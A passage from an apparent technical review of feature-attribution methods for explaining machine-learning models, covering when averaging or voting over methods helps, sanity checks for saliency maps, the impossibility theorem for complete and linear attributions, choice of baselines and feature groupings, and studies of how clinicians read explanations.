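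According to the identity behind the argument for averaging by Rieger and Hansen, the squared error of the mean equals the methods' average squared error minus their spread. To see why, split each method's error into its distance from the mean and the error of the mean:

$$\phi^{(j)} - \phi^* = \big(\phi^{(j)} - \bar\phi\big) + \big(\bar\phi - \phi^*\big)$$

Squaring the right-hand side gives two squares and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero over the methods because their differences from the mean add up to zero, which leaves the identity.

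In the sepsis example, the three methods gave lactate scores of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.10. Suppose method B's score of 0.35 is correct. The squared errors are then 0.0025, 0 and 0.0625, which average 0.0217. The variance of the scores around their mean of 0.283 is 0.0172. Subtracting the variance from the average error, using unrounded figures, gives the squared error of the mean, 0.0044. Averaging the scores therefore removes about four fifths of the error expected from picking a method at random, but it is still less accurate than using method B alone.

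The mean beats the best method only if the spread exceeds the gap between the average error and the best method's error. Here the gap is 0.0217 and the spread is only 0.0172.

A correct score may not exist. Decker and colleagues prove a weighted version of the identity that doesn't need one, because it applies to any quality measure that is a mean squared error, such as infidelity. Its guarantee is no stronger, though, because it still compares the combination with the weighted average of its members, not with the best member.

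### The condition for two methods

With two methods, the condition for a useful mixture is simple. Let $a$ be the mean squared error of the worse method, $b$ that of the better one, and $c$ the average product of their errors, or shared error. If the worse method has weight $w$, the error of the mixture is

$$Q(w) = a\,w^2 + 2c\,w(1-w) + b\,(1-w)^2$$

At $w = 0$, where the better method has all the weight, the slope of $Q$ is $2(c - b)$. Adding a little of the worse method therefore lowers the error only if the shared error $c$ is less than the better method's own error $b$. In that case, the best weight for the worse method is $(b-c)/(a+b-2c)$.

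The earlier example had $a = 0.4$, $b = 0.2$ and $c = 0.1$, and the best weight was 0.25. Now suppose the two methods' errors overlap more:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The mixture's error is then $0.2 + 0.1w + 0.1w^2$, which increases with $w$, so the best mixture gives all the weight to the better method. A plain average would have an error of 0.275, more than a third higher than the better method's 0.2.

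The plain average must meet a stricter condition, $a + 2c < 3b$. If the worse method's error is three times the better method's, the average can beat the better method only when the two methods tend to err in opposite directions.

Adding more methods cannot remove an error that they all share. If $k$ methods each have an error of $s$ and every pair has a shared error of $c$, their mean has an error of $c + (s - c)/k$. With $s = 0.2$ and $c = 0.15$, the error of the mean is 0.175 with two methods and 0.155 with ten, and it never falls below 0.15, however many are added. Decker and colleagues saw a similar levelling off when they optimised for faithfulness on ResNet18. Infidelity fell from 2.69 with two methods to 2.46 with three and 2.43 with five, and adding a sixth and seventh brought no further improvement.

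A team can estimate $a$, $b$ and $c$ from the same altered inputs it would use to fit weights, so it can check the condition before merging anything.

### Voting with and without a filter

Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, studied when voting beats the best single method. They explained two networks, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, on ImageNet and three medical datasets: blood cells, skin lesions and breast scans. They used ten attribution methods:

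- the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients
- guided backpropagation and its close relative, deconvolution
- DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through the network
- two gradient-based approximations of SHAP
- occlusion and feature ablation, which both replace parts of the image

The team averaged the pixel scores within patches of 14 by 14 pixels. They then merged the results with five rules: simple averaging, Borda, Kemeny–Young, reciprocal rank fusion and Schulze.

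The theory behind the four voting rules assumes that each ranking $\pi$ is a noisy copy of one correct ranking $\pi^*$, and that large errors are exponentially rarer than small ones:

$$P(\pi \mid \pi^*) \propto \exp\big[-\gamma\, d(\pi, \pi^*)\big]$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two rankings, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly the probability falls. Because $\pi^*$ is unknown, Xu and colleagues substituted the ensemble's own ranking and measured each member's distance from it on every image. They then used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares observed values with a theoretical distribution, to check whether these distances fitted the formula. For the filtered ensembles, they kept only the "top-n" explanations, using the smallest $n$ that passed the test.

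The paper reports results for ResNet-18 on two of the datasets. The deletion score measures how well the network still classifies images after the 20 top-ranked patches are masked. Lower is better, as in other deletion tests. The other measure, $C_d$, tracks whether individual predictions stay the same after masking, and the paper's table also marks lower as better.

| Explanation | ImageNet, deletion | ImageNet, $C_d$ | Skin lesions, deletion | Skin lesions, $C_d$ |
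|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Simple average | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Borda, unfiltered | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Borda, filtered | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion, unfiltered | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion, filtered | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Schulze, unfiltered | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
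| Schulze, filtered | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Kemeny–Young, unfiltered | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Kemeny–Young, filtered | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

Without the filter, no ensemble beat the best single method on ImageNet. On skin lesions, Borda and Kemeny–Young beat the best single method by 0.01 on deletion. With the filter, all four voting rules beat it on deletion by 0.02 to 0.04 across both datasets.

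However, the best single method still scored better than every filtered ensemble on $C_d$ for ImageNet, with 0.34 against 0.37 or more. This assumes that $C_d$ is the share of predictions that stay the same, so that lower is better. The table implies this reading, and the other figures make more sense under it, but the paper's text defines $C_d$ as the share that change, which would reverse the comparison. The filtered ensembles were also less robust to salt-and-pepper noise in the skin images, which changed their deletion scores by 0.066 to 0.099, compared with 0.033 for the best single method.

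Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to the noise model and conclude that voting works when the members' errors fit the formula. But the filter also makes the ensemble smaller, and they don't explain how they choose the top $n$ explanations. If "top" means best on a quality measure, the gain may come simply from discarding poor explanations. Mahlau and Nolde, who used no noise model, also got their best deletion score with only two methods.

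Comparing the filtered voting rules with two baselines would help to separate these possibilities. The first is a simple average of the explanations that passed the filter, since the paper reports only an average of all ten methods. The second is an ensemble of the same size made of explanations that failed the filter. If either baseline did as well as the voting rules, the noise model would explain little of their performance.

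The test may also miss mistakes that the methods share. It measures distances from the ensemble's ranking rather than from the correct one, so the methods can cluster around a wrong answer and still pass.

The voting theory also assumes that the rankings are independent. Xu and colleagues examined this by training models on separate parts of the data and combining explanations across them. They report no meaningful difference from models trained on the same data, but give the figures in an online repository rather than in the paper. Separating the data makes the models more independent but not the explanation methods, so the experiment cannot show whether ten related methods count as ten separate votes.

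### Near-duplicates and shared mistakes

Some attribution methods with different names compute almost the same thing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, cite a proof that DeepLIFT and one form of layer-wise relevance propagation both equal gradient times input when the baseline is zero and the network has no bias terms and uses the common ReLU activation (which turns negative values into zero). Sarpong and Commey add that DeepLIFT approaches Integrated Gradients when the input is close to the baseline. Four of Xu and colleagues' ten methods are DeepLIFT, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and a SHAP variant built on DeepLIFT, so their ensemble may combine fewer than ten distinct explanations.

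For a duplicate, the shared error equals the method's own error, so the two-method condition fails and the copy adds no information. However, it can still change the ranking in a plain average. If the hospital added a copy of method C to its three methods, the white-cell count would rise from 0.233 to 0.325 and overtake lactate, which would fall from 0.283 to 0.238. A copy of method A would instead move the respiratory rate past the white-cell count into second place.

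Methods that work differently can also make the same mistake. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) reviews proofs and experiments on suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome but help a model cancel noise in another feature. Suppose a laboratory device drifts, so that a lactate reading contains the true value plus the drift, and another column records the drift alone. A good model for predicting sepsis subtracts the drift from the reading. The drift is not associated with sepsis, but plain gradients, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all give such variables non-zero scores.

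Whether this counts as an error depends on what the expert wants to know. The score is faithful because the model does use the drift, but it misleads a physician who takes every high-scoring feature for a sign of disease. Averaging the four methods would not remove the score, and their agreement might make the physician more confident in that misreading.

### Explanations that barely depend on the model

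An explanation of a network should change when the network does. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in two ways. The first test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compares the resulting attribution maps with the original. The second retrains the network on shuffled labels until it predicts more than 95% of them correctly, which it can do only by memorising them. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same map as the original network, the map could not be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

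Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, and in the weight test their maps hardly changed even when every layer's weights were randomized. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced very similar images.

Guided Grad-CAM, an early ensemble by Selvaraju and colleagues, multiplies the Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps. It failed the weight randomization test although Grad-CAM had passed, so including a method that passes doesn't guarantee that the combination will pass. In a plain average, maps that don't depend on the model's weights dilute those that do. If two of three maps stay the same when the weights are randomized, two thirds of the average stays the same as well.

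When the network's weights were randomized, the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird in the image, and the rank correlation between the absolute scores before and after stayed high. But the rank correlation between the signed scores dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. For these two methods, much of the information about the network is therefore in the signs, which Decker and colleagues discard when they take absolute values before merging.

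*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) similarly reports that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified, including DeepLIFT, responded to random weights. Researchers have kept using the tests, for example on object detectors in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) and on a new image classifier in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

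*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) objects that the result depends on the task. For example, an image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A random network may preserve the digit's outline, so a map of that network will highlight the digit. A correct map of the trained network will highlight it too, so the two maps will look alike even if the attribution method is sound.

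They therefore built tasks in which the correct map should differ from the outline of everything in the image. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random network. Results were much the same on digits combined with rectangles or circles. Plain gradients also passed, so the modified test gave no reason to prefer them over guided backpropagation.

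Yona and Greenfeld rely mostly on example maps, although Adebayo and colleagues had warned against judging maps by eye. Even so, the examples are hard to reconcile with the view that guided backpropagation only detects edges. Rieger and Hansen's results also count against that view, since guided backpropagation beat an edge detector in their deletion test on every network. Both sides agree that a method which ignores the model cannot explain it. It remains uncertain whether a method's failure on one task rules it out for another. A hospital should therefore run the test on its own network and images, and treat a pass as a minimum requirement.

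### Methods that answer different questions

When methods have different baselines or definitions, the spread between them isn't noise that averaging can remove.

The patient in the earlier example has a systolic pressure of 100, and the two baselines are 120 and 90. If the model's predicted risk rises by a fixed amount for each unit the pressure falls, blood pressure scores +20 times that amount against the first baseline and −10 times against the second. The mean is +5 times that amount, which is the score against a patient with a pressure of 105, a comparison no clinician asked for. If the clinicians want to know how the patient differs from others on the ward, the method that uses the ward as its baseline already has zero error, and mixing in the other method adds error.

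Sarpong and Commey list five choices that define what an attribution method computes: how it represents a missing feature, which reference it uses, which path it follows between the reference and the input, how it alters the input, and what quantity it passes back through a network. A team can write down the choices that apply to each method and merge only the methods whose differences don't matter to the expert.

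Some variation in attribution maps comes from the model, not the attribution methods. *Signal or noise* (2026) examined networks trained to classify electrocardiograms, using the same data and task but different random starts. All performed well, yet their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. Merging several methods for one of these networks would not remove this variation. The paper also points out that a highlight on the T wave, one of the bumps in a heartbeat's trace, could refer to its height, shape or timing. Merging more attribution maps would not show a cardiologist which one it refers to.

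### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a theorem about what a user can infer from attribution scores about the model's behaviour near an input. Sarpong and Commey instead summarise it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of desirable properties.

This section covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function and baseline.

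Suppose two models predict risk from lactate alone, and both predict 0.3 at the baseline lactate of 1.5 and 0.7 at the patient's lactate of 4. Any complete method must give lactate a score of 0.4 in both models. But in the first model the risk is still rising at 4, while in the second it peaked at 3 and is falling. A physician who asks whether a slightly lower lactate would reduce the predicted risk needs opposite answers for the two models, and the identical scores can't provide them.

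The theorem extends this to many features. It assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain simple piecewise linear functions, as reasonably large neural networks are. Then for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model in the class shows exactly that behaviour while every complete and linear method gives the feature exactly that score. It follows that any rule for inferring local behaviour from such scores satisfies

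$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability of not reporting it when it is absent. Both are taken for the least favourable model. A coin toss achieves 0.5 on each, so the scores do not guarantee better results than guessing.

Combining complete and linear methods that share a baseline does not help, because a weighted average of them is also complete and linear if the weights add up to one. The theorem therefore applies to the average too. Comparing the methods would not expose the problem either, because they all give the feature in question the same attribution in the models that the proof constructs.

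The theorem describes the worst case, and real networks might be easier, but Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the problem is common. For a simple family of one-feature curves, they prove that the sign of a complete and linear score contradicts the slope of the model between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then tested how well attribution methods could tell whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but on images no method clearly beat guessing.

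These results show that SHAP scores are a poor guide to what happens when a feature changes a little, though they can still be correct as contributions relative to a baseline. The gradient is provably reliable for very small changes, so averaging it with SHAP would probably give a less accurate answer.

For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model again. Suppose its output can change by at most $L$ per unit of a feature, and the user wants to detect a change of at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. With $n$ random trials, the specificity is 1 and the sensitivity is

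$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five trials give a sensitivity of 92% for one feature. The number of trials grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 trials for ten features. This testing is feasible for a few laboratory values or a watermark on an X-ray, but not for every pixel of an image.

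### Merge, use one method, or show the disagreement

A team can decide between these options by working through the following steps before it builds a display for experts.

1. Write down the expert's question. If it asks what the model would predict after a change in a feature, make the change, rerun the model and report the new prediction instead of an attribution.
2. Remove every method that explains a different output or uses a baseline that doesn't suit the question. If only one method remains, use it.
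3. Run the weight-randomisation test on the actual model, with the signs of the scores intact. Remove methods whose scores hardly change.
4. Compare the remaining methods over many cases. If two of them almost always agree because they compute nearly the same thing, give them one vote between them.
5. Choose a quality measure and select the best single method on one set of cases. On new cases, compare it with a plain average and, if the extra computing time is acceptable, with optimised weights.
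6. Merge only if the combination clearly beats the best single method on the new cases and does no worse on a measure that played no part in the fitting. Otherwise use the single method, which is easier to explain.
7. If the measures cannot identify a winner and the methods still disagree about a leading feature or a sign, show the disagreement. For the sepsis patient, the display would give the white-cell count's three scores, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.60, instead of an average of 0.23 that none of the methods produced.

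## Adapting features, baseline and detail to the expert's task

Attribution scores may be of little use to the expert, whether a team merges several methods or keeps the best one. A physician who wants to know why a patient is worse than yesterday gains little from 400 standardised inputs scored against an average patient. Task adjustment therefore starts from the expert's question, which determines which features to report, what comparison to make, how many scores to show and in what form. Here are four invented examples.

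| Question | Features | Comparison | Amount and form |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physician asks why this patient has a higher risk than others on the ward | Clinical signs with their measured values | Other patients on the ward | The largest few, as bars |
| The same physician asks what has changed overnight | Clinical signs | The patient's own values yesterday | Only the signs that changed |
| A radiologist asks which structure a finding depends on | Anatomical regions | The same region without disease | An outline on the image |
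| An auditor asks whether the model uses anything it should not | Every input, including administrative ones | A broad sample of cases | A full table |

### Features an expert can recognise

*The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) draws on projects in five fields, including child welfare, cardiac surgery and satellite monitoring. In every field, confusion about the features was a major obstacle to using the model. Child-welfare screeners, who decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate, worked with a linear model that had more than 400 features. All the features had plain-English names, but the screeners still struggled with some, such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE".

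Developers usually transform data to suit the model. Zytek and colleagues recommend further transformations to suit the reader:

- Turn yes-or-no columns back into categories, so that "gender is male: true" becomes "gender: male".
- Show values in their original units instead of standardised ones.
- Divide numbers at meaningful points, for example into infants, toddlers and teenagers.
- Combine closely related features, such as referrals for physical, sexual and emotional abuse.
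- Mark values that the software filled in because the real measurement was missing.
- Link a summary to its raw data. In the cardiac surgery project, the pulse signal itself was often more useful to clinicians than its average.

This advice comes from project experience, and the paper does not compare displays with and without each change. The team reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features and found only one that had measured interpretability in a user study.

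Converting features back to their original units can also change the scores. If a gradient is 0.3 per standard deviation of lactate, and the standard deviation is 1.5 mmol/L, the gradient is 0.2 per mmol/L. SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores stay the same because they measure the feature's total contribution.

Better wording cannot fix every confusing feature. One screener understood a feature indicating that two parents' dates of birth were missing, but objected that it appeared to lower the child's risk substantially, which the screener could not believe. Hiding the feature would have made the explanation more plausible, but it would also have removed a useful warning.

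Administrative features raise the same problem in hospitals. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, explained models that predict when ward patients will deteriorate. SHAP gave an administrative feature, such as length of stay, the top score in 37% of the correct predictions from boosted trees and 13% of those from a neural network. A physician cannot treat length of stay, but leaving it out of the explanation would make the second-ranked feature look like the main reason for the prediction.

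The same models used several features derived from each vital sign, such as its minimum, maximum and slope. Brankovic and colleagues traced each feature back to its vital sign, which is a sensible unit for a clinician. They report that the methods agreed on the top feature in 84% of cases by exact name and 82% by vital sign. These figures cannot both be right for the same cases, because methods with the same top feature also have the same top vital sign.

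### Regions of an image

For images, experts think in terms of organs or other structures, while models use pixels. Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024), in *The FIX Benchmark*, measured how well automatic methods divide data into parts that experts recognise. Their score is

$$\mathrm{FIXScore}(G, x) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{1}{|G[i]|}\sum_{g \in G[i]} \mathrm{ExpertAlign}(g, x)$$

$G$ is the set of proposed regions, and $G[i]$ contains the regions that include pixel $i$. A pixel outside every region counts as zero. If experts have marked the structures, ExpertAlign is the region's largest overlap with any one structure, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area. For example, a 300-pixel region that shares 200 pixels with a 400-pixel organ has an overlap of 200/500, or 0.4.

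The table gives results for two medical datasets. Surgeons marked the structures in the gallbladder images. For the chest X-rays, Jin and colleagues used outlines predicted by another model, because they found no dataset with both diagnoses and marked anatomy.

| Way of dividing the image | Gallbladder surgery | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image as one region | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Square patches | 0.03 | 0.10 |
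| Quickshift (joins similar neighbouring pixels) | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Watershed (treats brightness as a landscape and floods it) | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Segment Anything (a large general-purpose model) | 0.36 | 0.32 |

On the surgical images, every method scored lower than leaving the image whole. The score for a single region is the share of the image that the largest marked structure covers, which averages 46% here. An undivided image gives a surgeon no information about location, so a team should compare any FIXScore with this figure before relying on it. Smaller parts scored better on texts that people had rated for politeness or emotion, where single words matched the experts' categories better than phrases or sentences did.

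FIXScore measures how plausible the regions are, not how faithful an explanation is, because it does not use the model's predictions. A team can use it to choose regions and then score them with the attribution method. The regions should cover the whole image, including the background. If a chest X-ray had regions only for lungs, heart and bones, the explanation could not show that the model relied on a hospital's marker in the corner.

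Methods also tend to agree more when their scores are compared by region instead of by pixel. Pirie compared Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients on images of newborns in a pain-assessment task and found higher agreement for regions such as the nose and mouth than for pixels. Pirie gives no figures. Some increase is expected, because adding up scores within a region evens out small differences in position.

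### Adding scores or treating a group as one feature

The two common ways to score a group of features such as "vital signs" are to score each feature and add up the results, or to treat the group as a single feature from the start. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) takes the second approach, using whole groups as the players in the Shapley formula.

Suppose a model returns 1 only when features $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all present, and 0 otherwise. If we reveal the features one at a time, the last one gets all the credit. Each feature comes last in a third of the orders, so each scores 1/3, and $a$ and $b$ together get 2/3. If we instead treat $a$ and $b$ as a single feature, it comes last in half the orders, so the pair gets 1/2.

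Both calculations are correct. Adding the scores divides an interaction by the number of features involved, while grouping first divides it by the number of groups. But a physician can't learn from either one that the output would fall by 1 if $a$ and $b$ were both absent, and would have to rerun the model to find out.

Jullum and colleagues prove that the two calculations agree if the groups are statistically independent and the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group. In their simulations, correlation between groups made the results differ even for a linear model. When features are independent, interactions between only two features should make no difference, because both calculations split them equally. But the team measured a large difference for one such non-linear model, most likely because of error in their sampled estimates.

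Grouping features first has an advantage when the same information can be recorded in different ways. *Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) describes a credit model with three features: late payments of under three months, late payments of over three months, and income. The example applicant is deliberately extreme, with 40 late payments of over three months and an income value of 20. The baseline is zero for every feature. Either value alone raises the predicted risk of default almost to 1, so each feature gets an attribution score of about 1/2.

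Suppose the lender instead records the total number of late payments and the number over three months. The predictions do not change, but three features can now each push the risk almost to 1, and each scores about 1/3. The summed score for late payments therefore rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If we group the late-payment features before computing scores, the group scores 1/2 either way. Chen and colleagues prove that a group's score stays the same under any reversible rewriting of the features within it. Linear rewritings such as this one also leave summed Integrated Gradients scores unchanged.

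A lender that has to name the principal reasons for a refusal has good reason to prefer a score that does not depend on how the data are split into features. If it also needs scores for the members of the group, it can use Owen values, which divide the group's score among them. In the example with $a$, $b$ and $c$, each feature in the pair gets 1/4 from the pair's score of 1/2.

Grouping also saves computing time. According to Jullum and colleagues, replacing 50 features with five groups reduces the computation needed for an exact calculation by a factor of more than ten trillion. But grouping can hide which features affected the prediction. In their car insurance example, the group "personal information" contains 13 features, including income, gender and distance to work. A customer who learns that personal information raised the predicted chance of a claim cannot tell whether gender contributed.

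### Choosing the comparison

The baseline should match the expert's question because it changes the scores. Suppose a model predicts risk as 0.2 times lactate, and a patient's lactate is 4 mmol/L. Against a healthy level of 1, lactate contributes 0.6, which suits an emergency physician who asks how far the patient is from healthy. A ward physician who asks how this patient differs from the others could use the ward average of 3 instead, which gives 0.2. If lactate was 4.5 yesterday, using that level as the baseline gives −0.1, because the patient has improved even though the level is still high.

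All three are correct answers to different questions, so the team should let the expert choose the comparison, then state it next to the scores. "Lactate +0.2 compared with other patients on this ward" is much harder to misread than "lactate +0.2".

A feature that has the same value in the patient and in the baseline gets an attribution score of zero. The study of cancer-risk explanations described below, *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024), compared each patient with a healthy 40-year-old of the same sex. Sex therefore always scored zero, whether or not it affected the predicted risk. That is reasonable for a doctor assessing symptoms, but it would mislead an auditor checking for differences between men and women.

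The reference values shown on a chart also have to match the baseline used to compute the scores. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study of cardiovascular professionals, participants liked SHAP charts but asked for reference lines for normal ranges. If the software computed the scores against an average cardiac patient, adding those lines could lead readers to think the scores measured distance from normal. The team should either recompute the scores against normal values or label the two references separately.

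### Using causal knowledge

An expert often knows that one feature causes another. Ordinary Shapley values ignore this and average over every order in which one could reveal the features. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) instead lets the user give some orders more weight:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\big[v(S_{\pi,i} \cup \{i\}) - v(S_{\pi,i})\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is an order, $w(\pi)$ is its weight, and $S_{\pi,i}$ is the set of features that come before feature $i$. The weights add up to 1, and equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value.

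Suppose a drug raises the heart rate, and the patient's record includes both the drug and the heart rate, but the model reads only the heart rate. Learning that the patient took the drug raises the expected prediction by 0.3, because the heart rate is probably high. Learning the heart rate brings the total rise to 0.4, whether or not we know about the drug.

| Order | Drug | Heart rate |
|---|---|---|
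| Both orders equally | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Cause first | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Effect first | 0.00 | 0.40 |

Putting the cause first suits a physician who wants to trace a high prediction to its origin. The heart rate then gets credit only for what it adds once the drug is known. Putting the effect first shows the immediate reason for the prediction. Cause-first scores are unsuitable for an auditor who wants to find out which columns the model uses, because they give most of the credit to the drug, which the model doesn't use.

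A user who lacks a complete causal diagram can put a single known cause first and treat all the other orders equally, as the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains. *Beyond Shapley* (2026) studies the case where the diagram is complete and the weights can be derived from it. The software package described in *shapr* (2025) lets users arrange features in causal stages. It also offers causal Shapley values, a related method that requires the user to specify whether hidden common causes affect the features in each stage. The scores depend on these assumptions, so the display should show them.

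### How much to show, and in what form

*Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review of health professionals' views, found that they preferred grouped features in order of contribution, simple charts, and risks given as whole-number percentages. They also wanted the patient's results next to the explanation. Decimals, negative values and outputs that did not add up to 100% confused them. Rounding decimals is harmless, but removing negative values hides the evidence against a prediction.

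*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour* (2025) reports an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians that tested whether clinical language helps. The participants, who had prescribed blood products before surgery, decided on written cases, saw the system's advice and then decided again. They received the advice in three forms, in varying order: the result only, the result with SHAP scores, and the result with SHAP scores and a clinical explanation. Weight of advice measures how far they moved from their first decision toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. It is 0 if they ignored the advice and 1 if they adopted it completely.

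| Average | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Trust | 25.7 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability, out of 100 | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

SHAP scores raised usability by about half a standard deviation, and the clinical explanation raised it by another third of a standard deviation. The SHAP scores also accounted for most of the gains in trust and satisfaction. Clinicians found the three versions about equally complex, so the clinical explanation probably did not help by making the system simpler.

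The effect on decisions varied between departments, though the groups were small. In emergency departments, the weight of advice rose from 0.43 to 0.69 with SHAP and to 0.83 with the clinical explanation. In surgical departments, it rose from 0.48 to 0.50 with SHAP and to 0.58 with the clinical explanation, which could be due to chance.

The last two versions contained the same attribution, so the extra gain came from the added text. The text used familiar language, but it also gave clinicians more to read and possibly medical reasoning that was not in the scores. The experiment cannot separate these influences, and it did not test a clinical explanation without SHAP. A higher weight of advice also does not mean better decisions, since clinicians who followed wrong advice would raise it too.

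Rago and colleagues varied both the attribution method and the form of the explanation. They explained predictions from QCancer, an algorithm that estimates cancer risk, to 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. The methods were SHAP and Occlusion-1, which sets one feature at a time to its baseline value and measures the change in estimated risk.

One fictitious patient is a 65-year-old woman who smokes heavily and has indigestion, little appetite and difficulty swallowing. QCancer puts her risk of cancer of the gullet or stomach at 31.9%. Without the difficulty swallowing, it would be 1.1%, so Occlusion-1 gives that feature a score of 30.8 percentage points. The six scores in her explanation add up to about 108 points, more than three times her risk, because the factors reinforce each other and removing any one removes much of the risk. Occlusion-1 scores are easy to interpret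 one at a time, but readers should not add them up. SHAP scores do add up, but each is an average over many combinations of features.

All participants saw a SHAP chart. Half compared it with an Occlusion-1 chart and half with Occlusion-1 in sentences. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants rated themselves as understanding Occlusion-1 better than SHAP, by 0.45 points among the public and 0.58 among the students. Much of this difference seems to come from the sentences, which participants rated 0.80 and 0.67 points above the SHAP chart. Ratings for the two charts differed by 0.04 and 0.51 points, and neither difference was statistically significant.

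Trust followed a different pattern. The public trusted the sentences 0.46 points more than the SHAP chart, while the students trusted the Occlusion-1 chart 0.57 points more than the SHAP chart. Rago and colleagues did not test SHAP in sentences because they saw no way to put it into words accurately and clearly. The study therefore cannot fully separate the effect of the attribution method from the effect of using a chart or sentences.

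Participants also had to pick the correct description of a score from four options. Only the students shown Occlusion-1 explanations did reliably better than the 25% expected from guessing, with about 39% correct. A preference for an explanation is therefore weak evidence that people understand its scores.

For some decisions, another kind of explanation may be more persuasive than feature scores. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, participants' average agreement with the system's advice was 0.76 when it came with example cases and 0.63 with feature contributions. As with weight of advice, higher agreement is an improvement only if the advice is right.

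### What an adjustment leaves out

Renaming or reordering features, converting units correctly and rounding sensibly don't make the explanation less faithful. Changing the baseline or the causal order produces different scores, which can be just as faithful to the new question. The team only has to state the comparison and any causal assumptions.

Grouping, shortening and simplifying lose information. In the sepsis example, suppose the hospital combines the scores for respiratory rate and blood pressure into one "vital signs" group. Under method A, the group scores 0.45 and ranks above lactate at 0.40, although neither vital sign does so alone. Under method C, the group scores −0.14, which hides that respiratory rate raised the predicted risk. The display can prevent this by showing the positive and negative parts, +0.06 and −0.20, and letting the physician open the group.

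A shortened list should end with a line that gives the total score of the features it omits. If the hospital shows only the top three features from method A, that line would read "two other features: +0.15". When the omitted scores have opposite signs, the list should show the positive and negative totals separately, because their sum may be close to zero even if both are large.

When a display uses categories or sentences, experts should still be able to trace them back to the numbers. If a model uses exact age, two patients in the category "over 65" may have quite different scores for age, so the display should give the age as well as the category. A sentence such as "the high lactate suggests poor circulation" combines an attribution with a medical interpretation. The team should mark which part comes from the model, because the scores show only that lactate raised the prediction.

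An expert can still recover the original scores after these additions, but weights learned from expert masks change the scores themselves to match what experts expect.

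## Fitting explanations to experts' annotations and preferences

Attribution maps often miss the regions that radiologists consider relevant. A team can use the radiologists' annotations to fit a regression or a small network that combines several methods' maps to approximate an expert mask. It can also use people's judgements of relevance to decide which scores to display. Both approaches make explanations more plausible, but neither tests whether the model relied on the regions that people chose.

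### Learning a combination from masks

The fitting procedure has four steps:

1. Experts mark the relevant region in a set of images.
2. The team runs several attribution methods on the same images.
3. It fits a regression or a network that takes the maps as input and predicts the mask.
4. For a new image without a mask, it runs the methods again and displays the predicted mask as the explanation.

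In *Ensemble Image Explainable AI (XAI) Algorithm for Severe Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, Zou, Goh and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to a network that predicts the risk of death from pneumonia. They used kernel ridge regression to combine SHAP with Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, and three radiologists evaluated the results.
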